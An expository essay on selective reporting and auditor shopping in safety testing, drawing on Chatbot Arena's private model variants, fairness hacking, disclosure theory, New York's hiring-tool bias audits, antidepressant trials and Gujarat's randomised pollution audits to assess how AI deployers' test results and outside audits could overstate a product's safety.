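The best-documented case of AI developers choosing among private test results comes from a ranking of models' general abilities. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the operators turn the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reported that some developers tested several unreleased variants there and could withdraw scores they did not want to publish.

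The researchers found the private variants by asking anonymous models on the site who had made them. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta then made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place.

To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

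In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the paper. It gave the identical copies' scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20. It argued that the gap was ordinary statistical noise because these ranges overlap. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the site rated one copy as truly better, but a developer that submits two copies and publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise.

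The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators said a gain of that size came from testing twenty variants and objected that the gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. The operators calculated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

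The error ranges for the two Aya copies imply more luck than that, probably because those copies had collected fewer votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 identical copies with ranges that wide would score roughly 23 to 31 points above the true value. The simulation's 100 points are a poor measure of luck because its variants had different true scores, so the best one really was better than the rest.

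The operators think part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. Deployers can make the same argument. If the bank builds ten versions of its chatbot and releases the safest one, its customers benefit. But that version's measured failure rate will usually be too low, because it probably won partly by luck. The bank needs a new test of that version before it publishes a rate.

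The operators, now called Arena, have adopted a similar remedy. In their reply to the paper, they said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers any model tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried. It treats the model's score as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes".

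A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. They cannot stop a test of a model that is already public. The policy does not require anyone to publish the number of variants tested.

The Arena case shows that companies run many private tests and publish selectively when the rules allow it, but it involves developers competing for a high rank and doesn't show how often deployers do this with safety tests. Selective reporting would be easier for deployers because they can control the whole process. On Arena, visitors write the prompts and cast the votes, the operators hold the records, and outsiders could find the private variants by questioning the models. A bank that runs Promptfoo on its own machines controls the prompts, the scoring,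 the records and access to the versions it tests.

### Fairness hacking

A tester can also get many chances at the result they want from a single set of results by analysing it in different ways. Meding and Hagendorff call this *fairness hacking* when someone does it to make an algorithm look fair or unfair. The tester can keep one measure of fairness and vary the personal attributes they examine, such as age or race, or keep one attribute and try several measures.

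Meding and Hagendorff invented 100 people and gave each of them 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes unrelated to how an algorithm treated them. By chance, the algorithm's treatment of people with and without some attributes still differed greatly, so a tester could pick one attribute to allege bias or another to deny it.

They then trained a simple model on real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health care survey, to predict how much care patients would use. They compared its results across 134 yes-or-no attributes. The results for race were as follows, in percentage points.

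| Measure | What it compares between groups | Difference | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of actual high users the model identifies | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | Share of wrong predictions | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | Share predicted to be high users | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

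An interval that includes zero is consistent with no difference. All three measures show a significant difference before the correction, but only statistical parity does afterwards. The correction makes sense for someone searching 134 attributes for any sign of bias, because a few will look bad by chance. But a company asked only about race could exploit it by adding 133 other attributes, correcting for all 134, and reporting no significant racial difference on two of the three measures.

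Trying different measures gives a tester even more freedom. Meding and Hagendorff applied twelve fairness measures to race in the same data. Eight pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against white people. In another experiment with invented data, they deliberately made an algorithm far less accurate for one group, but three of the measures still showed no significant bias.

People can also disagree about measures in good faith. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, of bias against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Because the groups reoffended at different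 rates, the tool could not satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking.

The invented bank can also choose among several measures after a single run. It could report successes per attempt or per goal, the average across categories or the worst category, and verdicts from a strict judge or a lenient one. These three choices give eight possible results. The bank could publish all eight, similar to the multiverse analysis that Gringras cites as a safeguard against fairness hacking, or it could justify one combination before seeing any results.

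### Correcting for the number of tests

The correction in the fairness example, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable chance of an error by the number of tests. If the bank wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass across ten runs, each run may have at most a 0.5 percent chance. With a 2 percent pass line, a run then needs 263 prompts without a failure to pass, because 0.98²⁶³ is just under 0.005. If the bank kept using 149 prompts per run, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2 percent would have about a 40 percent chance of getting through at least one of the ten runs without a failure.

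A correction can also make a product look safer if it is applied to the wrong error. *PresenceBench* used the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's because it starts with the most significant result and relaxes the standard for each later one. It raised the *p*-value for the extra safety failures from 0.116 to 0.579, both above the 0.05 cutoff for significance. Raising *p*-values guards against false alarms, which is reasonable in exploratory research. A buyer worries more about false passes, so a correction for buyers should make it harder to pass.

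If one pass in ten runs is enough, the bank has to correct for the number of runs, because each extra run gives an unsafe chatbot another chance to pass. If the bank must instead show separately that the chatbot is below the threshold in all eight categories, it needs no correction to limit false passes, because extra categories only add ways to fail.

These corrections work only if the reader knows how many tests were run. Suppose half of all chatbots have a true failure rate of 1 percent and the other half 5 percent, and every deployer tests with 100 prompts and counts at most two failures as a pass. If each deployer runs the test once, about 11 percent of the chatbots that pass have the 5 percent failure rate. If each can run it up to ten times and publishes only a pass, that share rises to 42 percent. The published reports look the same in both cases, so a reader who assumes a single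 run will trust the reports from repeated testing far too much.

Even an honest deployer may not know how many runs to count. If the bank's software runs the attack test automatically after every code change, the bank may have hundreds of results by the end of the year. Some come from broken test scripts, some from versions that no customer ever used, and some from the version it released. The bank would have to decide which results count when it already knows which ones passed. It could avoid this problem by treating all of these runs as practice and deciding in advance that only one final run, on new prompts, will count.

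## Unfavourable results that are never published

A deployer whose product fails a test can keep the result to itself. Economic theory suggests that this should not help for long, because buyers can ask why a company has nothing to show them. Grossman argued this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* the same year. In their models, sellers know how good their products are and can stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers know this.

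### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose five banks have chatbots with failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. Each bank has measured its own rate exactly, buyers know that it has, and each bank wants to look as safe as possible.

1. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average rate, 3 percent. The banks at 1 and 2 percent are better than that, so they publish.
2. The silent banks now average 4 percent, so the bank at 3 percent publishes.
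3. The last two average 4.5 percent, so the bank at 4 percent publishes.
4. Only the bank at 5 percent is left, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence.

Milgrom's argument also covers vague claims. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst that a statement allows, so they read "below 5 percent" as just under 5 percent. "Our chatbot passed a safety test" is therefore worth almost nothing to them if the bank doesn't give the pass line, which could have been 20 percent.

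Real deployers do stay silent or vague, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail for them.

### Buyers who can't tell whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. Suppose there are now 100 banks, twenty at each failure rate, and only half at each rate have run a test. The untested banks have nothing to publish, so a tested bank can withhold a bad result and appear untested.

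If the tested banks at 4 and 5 percent stay silent, the silent group consists of 50 untested banks, which average 3 percent, and 20 tested ones, which average 4.5 percent. The average for the whole group is

(50 × 3 + 20 × 4.5) / 70 ≈ 3.4 percent.

A tested bank with a rate of 3 percent does better by publishing, while those at 4 and 5 percent do better by staying silent, so the process stops there. Buyers are right about the silent group on average, but they assume a rate of 3.4 percent both for a bank that knows its rate is 5 percent and for an untested bank with an excellent chatbot.

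Hiding an unfavourable result gets harder as testing becomes more common. If 90 of the 100 banks had run a test, silence would suggest a rate of 4.3 percent, and only the banks with a rate of 5 percent would gain from staying silent.

Buyers of AI products are often closer to the first case than the second. Even if they know a bank tests its chatbot, they may not know which attacks it tried. Promptfoo alone offers 157 attack generators, so a buyer who treated every missing result as a failure would have to reject every product on the market.

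### The cost of publishing

A bank may also stay silent about a fairly good result because publishing it could hurt the bank. Thieves might use the result to choose which attacks to try, or a customer's lawyer might quote it. Verrecchia (1983) analysed this reason for silence in *Discretionary Disclosure*.

In this version of the five-bank example, all five have tested, and publishing hurts a bank's business as much as an extra 1.25 points on its failure rate would. The bank at 4 percent would do as badly by publishing as a bank at 5.25 percent, so it does better to stay silent, because buyers will assume 5 percent at worst. The bank at 5 percent also stays silent, and buyers assume 4.5 percent for both. The bank at 3 percent still publishes, because the added 1.25 points bring it only to 4.25 percent, which is better than 4.5.

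Here too, buyers are right on average, but they can't tell apart the two banks that published nothing. Results are probably most damaging to publish when they concern attacks that steal money or data, which are also the attacks buyers most need to know about.

### Readers who are too trusting

Sellers gain most from withholding bad results when buyers read too little into their silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. A fully sceptical receiver would take silence to mean 1.

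In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender reported no number, unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose half the buyers of the five banks' chatbots draw no conclusion when a bank doesn't publish its failure rate, and assume the rate is 3 percent. The other half are sceptical and work out the true average for the silent banks. The banks with failure rates of 4 and 5 percent will then stay silent. Sceptical buyers assume a rate of 4.5 percent for these banks, so the average estimate across all buyers is 3.75 percent, which is lower than the rate either bank would have to publish. The trusting buyers underestimate the silent banks' failure rates by an average of 1.5 percentage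 points.

A laboratory game is only a rough guide to a market, and professional purchasers may be warier than the players were. But buyers of AI products rarely get the kind of feedback that made receivers sceptical, because the buyers would have to find out the failure rates that companies had not disclosed. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

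### When selection doesn't hurt the reader

A reader can learn more from a selected result than from a random one if the reader knows how the company selected it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the best results from a larger set with the same number of results picked at random. They found that selection can help or harm the reader, depending on how the random errors are distributed, and that it helps when they follow a normal distribution.

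Suppose the invented bank runs a 500-prompt test ten times on the same chatbot, with new prompts each time. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The lowest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too low on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.6 points. A reader who knows that the bank reported the best of ten runs can therefore add 1.5 points and get a more precise estimate than a single run would give. The average of all ten results would be even more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

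The correction fails if the reader doesn't know the number of runs. Even knowing the number helps little if the bank publishes only a pass, because in the earlier example with 100 prompts per run, a chatbot that should fail will probably pass at least one of ten runs.

### What AI developers leave out

The broadest evidence on what AI developers leave unreported concerns their models' social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

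They scored each report on each of seven topics, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reports about their own models averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Many of the release reports had nothing on a given topic.

| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation |
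|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Developers got a zero for every topic they left out, but the researchers found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these topics, so those sources rarely scored zero. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, still well below 2.64. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the tests were, so a thorough description of a poor test could score 3.

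The interviews suggest that some of the failure to report is deliberate. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". But the first interviewee also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator, so in some cases there may be no unpublished result to find. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting on privacy and working conditions partly to a lack of reliable methods.

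A developer's earlier reporting can help distinguish these explanations. Meta reported in detail on bias in its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Meta evidently knew how to run the tests, so inability is unlikely to explain the change. It may have stopped testing, or have tested and decided to report less.

The study covers general-purpose models, not the products that deployers build with them. Outsiders have probably published even less about those products, because third-party evaluators concentrate on the best-known models, such as Google's, and few will test one bank's chatbot.

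### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare source of evidence about deployers themselves. It applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote, and most of them rent the tools from a vendor. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. They must also notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

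That autumn, researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The resulting paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

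It would be tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers were hiding bad results. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer doesn't use an automated tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
- It has an audit and is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
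- It has an audit and notifies candidates by email or post instead of on its website.
- It has posted the documents where the students couldn't find them.

The third reason may be common, because the law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different legal duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York.

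Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 use a tool that the law covers. If 40 do, including the 18 that posted audits, at most 22 of the 373 others (6 percent) could be hiding an audit. If 300 do, up to 282 (76 percent) could be. The researchers call this *null compliance*, where an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. Dye's model has the same ambiguity, because outsiders cannot tell an innocent company from one with something to hide.

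There is still some evidence that employers withheld bad results. The audits report *impact ratios*, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people who worked in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, had ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search.

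This evidence doesn't prove that employers hid their results because the results were bad. The employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked. But hiding a bad result could make financial sense. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor audit can comply just by publishing it. Publishing could, however, give evidence to a federal regulator or someone suing for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In terms of Verrecchia's model, the cost of publishing is highest for the employers with the worst results.

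Even a published audit can omit unfavourable figures. The rules let employers leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason. The rule has a good statistical justification, because ratios from very small groups are unreliable, but it means readers learn least about the smallest minorities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also lets employers exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice.

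A regulator with investigative powers could find out which employers that publish no audit are hiding unfavourable results. But New York relied mainly on complaints, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know whether an employer used a tool that the law covers. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the right department. That department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. So readers can't assume that the published audits are sound either.

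The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If the department demanded those inventories, it could work out how many employers the law covers, which the Cornell students could not know.

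### When the missing results turn up

Researchers can measure the effect of selective publication only if they can recover the full set of results. Turner and colleagues did this for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). Drug companies seeking US approval must submit their trial results, including unfavourable ones, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering twelve drugs and 12,564 patients, and searched for each trial in medical journals.

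| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94 percent) appeared to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 (51 percent) had shown this.

Unpublished trials account for only part of that difference. If the journals had reported all 51 published trials in line with the FDA's verdicts, 37 would have been positive, or 73 percent. Eleven more trials raised the share to 94 percent because their published articles conveyed a positive result that the FDA had not found, and counting unpublished trials would not have revealed them.

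The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Their average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so selective reporting inflated it by about a third overall, and by 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. All twelve still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each drug. They could not determine how much of the selective reporting was due to companies and researchers not submitting their results, and how much to journals rejecting them.

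These percentages can't be applied to AI deployers because most of the pressures differ. A bank, for example, doesn't need a journal editor's approval to publish results on its own website. A drug trial is also hard to hide completely, since it takes months and involves hundreds of patients, doctors and regulators. An automated attack test is easier to hide because it can finish in an afternoon, and perhaps only one engineer will ever see the result.

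Outsiders can use the FDA's files to compare what companies found with what they published, and researchers can now also check public trial registries. AI deployers generally have no duty to send every test result to a regulator. Unless a deployer gives an outside assessor the right to publish, its failed tests may exist only in its own records, and nobody else can calculate how much its published results overstate the product's safety.

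## Choosing and paying the auditor

An outside auditor can run the tests and keep its own records, so the deployer no longer has the only record of a failed test. But the deployer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A deployer that uses this power to get a favourable opinion is audit shopping. Accountants call the practice opinion shopping and have worried about it for decades.

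### How a client shops

Suppose the invented bank wants an outside firm to confirm that its chatbot meets the 2 percent pass line, and four firms offer to do it. All four are honest and would test the eight attack categories equally, but their judges catch 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of real failures, with no false alarms. The chatbot's true failure rate is about 5 percent, so with enough prompts the firms would report failure rates of about 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 percent, and only the last firm would pass it.

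The bank has several chances to influence the result.

1. It chooses the firm. It can ask each one how it scores replies, or ask other banks how their audits went.
2. It negotiates the contract, which sets the attack categories, the attempt budget, the version under test and who may see the report.
3. It reads a draft and disputes the findings. If the draft lists five failures in 200 prompts, or 2.5 percent, the bank has to talk the auditor out of only one of them to pass.
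4. If the auditor won't budge, the bank can end the contract, publish nothing and hire another firm.

If the bank picked a firm at random and accepted the result, it would have a one-in-four chance of getting the lenient one. If it could dismiss up to two firms after reading their drafts, the chance would rise to three in four. If it knew the firms' reputations, it could hire the lenient one straight away.

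The bank could also pass with the strictest firm by limiting the audit to the five safest categories. The true average failure rate in those categories is 1.3 percent, so a judge that catches 90 percent of failures would report about 1.2 percent. Unlike in shopping for leniency, the auditor here has done its job well, so taking the choice of auditor away from the bank would not help. Somebody other than the bank would have to decide what the audit covers, or the auditor would need the right to widen it.

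*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, would give auditors that right, since important problems may come to light only once the work has begun. It would also let companies correct factual errors in a draft, which is fair because auditors make mistakes too. As a safeguard, the company's objections would be documented and, where appropriate, included in the final record. A reader could then see that the bank's draft had five failures and why the final version has four.

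### Evidence from financial audits

A company can succeed in shopping for a better audit opinion only if it can predict which auditor will be more lenient. Several US studies concluded that companies couldn't, because those that changed auditors got no better an opinion from the new auditor than their last one from the old auditor. Lennox (2000) challenged this conclusion with UK data in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*

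Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they change auditors can hide the effect of switching, because their finances may change too. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors. Last year, 50 of them got an unfavourable opinion. This year their finances are worse, and 70 would have got one from their old auditors, but only 50 get one from their new auditors. The number is the same in both years, even though switching has prevented 20 unfavourable opinions.

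Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it dismissed, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on companies that changed auditors and companies that didn't to predict how likely each one was to get an unfavourable opinion if it switched and if it stayed. He found that companies tended to choose the option that made an unfavourable opinion less likely.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to US companies between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals. This figure is approximate because it depends on how well the model predicts opinions. But the dismissals that looked like shopping also came later in the reporting period than others, as one would expect if companies were waiting to learn the current auditor's opinion.

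The US results suggest that disclosure does not solve the problem. US companies had to promptly report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the auditor, while UK companies had no equivalent duty to notify the stock exchange, but shopping occurred in both countries. Boards' audit committees, which are supposed to protect the integrity of the audit, were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like shopping. But independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, because they resigned or because managers removed them.

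*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used Lennox's method on Spanish companies and found that they shopped successfully by changing audit firms. It found no sign that they did so by changing partners, the individuals in charge of an audit, although earlier research in China had found this. A study of more than 11,000 distressed US companies from 2004 to 2012, reported in the trade publication Compliance Week, also found evidence of shopping and linked it to poorer audits.

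### What happens to strict auditors

If clients prefer lenient auditors, strict ones should lose business. According to CSU College of Business' *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, Cowle and Rowe found that audit firms that issued adverse opinions on clients' internal controls had 2.8 percent lower growth in client numbers and collected 4.2 percent less in fees. Strict firms that later issued fewer adverse opinions regained some of the lost growth. The penalties are modest, perhaps because changing auditors is expensive and only about 5 percent of companies do it each year. A deployer that buys one test at a time can switch much more easily.

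A change in US federal grant rules shows what auditors may do when business gets scarce. Non-profits that spend more than a threshold amount of federal grant money in a year must hire a private auditor to check how they used it. A 2015 reform raised the threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, so some auditors lost their smallest clients. *Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) compared auditors that had at least one client below the new threshold with auditors whose smallest clients were just above it.

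The affected auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average, in a market where the average auditor had 3.8. They then became more lenient with their remaining clients. Their rate of negative opinions fell by up to 41 percent, and their rate of adverse opinions, the most severe kind, fell by 84 percent. The comparison controls for lasting differences between clients, so better compliance by larger organisations is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The auditors had a reason to avoid negative opinions, since a client that kept a large grant after receiving one was 11.2 percent more likely to hire a different auditor the next time.

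Grant recipients had to select their auditors through open, competitive bidding, so a fair tender evidently doesn't remove the pressure on auditors. AI testing firms may face at least as much pressure, because many are small and demand for their work depends heavily on rules that governments are still writing. More competition among these firms could make the problem worse as long as clients choose who tests them.

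### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the rules for some audits and keep them the same for others.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator. The rules included safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But the work at a textile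 plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and ran in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four features.

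- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

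Near the end, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the readings of both groups of auditors with independent ones. The approximate results for all pollutants were as follows.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
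| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants were just inside the limit. For soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backchecks. With assigned auditors, 39 percent of readings and 14 percent of backchecks fell in that range, so some auditors were still skewing their results.

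Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, where their pay and future work didn't depend on pleasing the plant. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator acted most harshly against extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average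 effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants strongly affect it. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four features as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. They also argue that the features depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could keep a higher fee and skip the work. Even with backchecks, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned to firms.

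### What would carry over to AI tests

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool would be the easiest features to copy. A regulator or industry body could charge each deployer a standard fee and assign a firm from a list of qualified testers. Testers need more time to learn an AI product than auditors need to learn a chimney, so it might make sense to assign the same firm for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

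Backchecks could work too, but a single one would be weak evidence about an auditor. Suppose an auditor and a backchecker each send 100 new prompts to a chatbot with a true failure rate of 5 percent. The difference between their measured rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Averaging the difference over twenty clients would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 points, and an auditor that typically reported 2 percent where backcheckers found 5 would stand out. Deployers would have to keep the audited version available, or the backchecker might be testing a different product.

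Paying for agreement with the backcheck would be riskier. Both teams in Gujarat measured the same substances with the same equipment, so a large difference suggested that the auditor was wrong. But in an AI test, an auditor might find an attack that the backchecker didn't think of. A bonus for matching would penalize that auditor and encourage everyone to run the same familiar attacks. It would be better to deduct pay only for failures that the backchecker found and the auditor should have found too.

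Plants in Gujarat also faced two constraints that most AI deployers don't. The rules listed the pollutants and their legal limits, so a plant could not ask its auditor to leave out the worst ones. If the bank could still choose the attack categories, it could pick the five safest, and a randomly assigned auditor would report honestly on only those. Plants also knew that the regulator could shut them down, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. A truthful report on a chatbot might change nothing if no regulator or customer acts on it.

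Even in Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't noticeably change that. New York has the same problem with missing bias audits, and assigning better auditors doesn't solve it.

### AI auditing in late 2026

The AI industry has adopted few of these protections. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of leading developers as of December 2025 and found that most took place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Some developers didn't name their evaluators. Evaluators also relied on developers' goodwill for access to future models, which could discourage them from publishing bad news.

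In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord that included outside assessment of their safeguards but set no deadlines. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

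Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For instance, one could hire the firm that helped design the controls under review and agree on a narrow scope. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, so the article's case for accreditation deserves some caution. But the objection is sound, because little in the accord would stop a signatory from shopping for an auditor.

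Two of the signatories have given outsiders more access than the accord seems to require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, the non-profit evaluator, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, but it chose METR itself, whereas banks can't choose their examiners.

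In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). All four agree the scope of their work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

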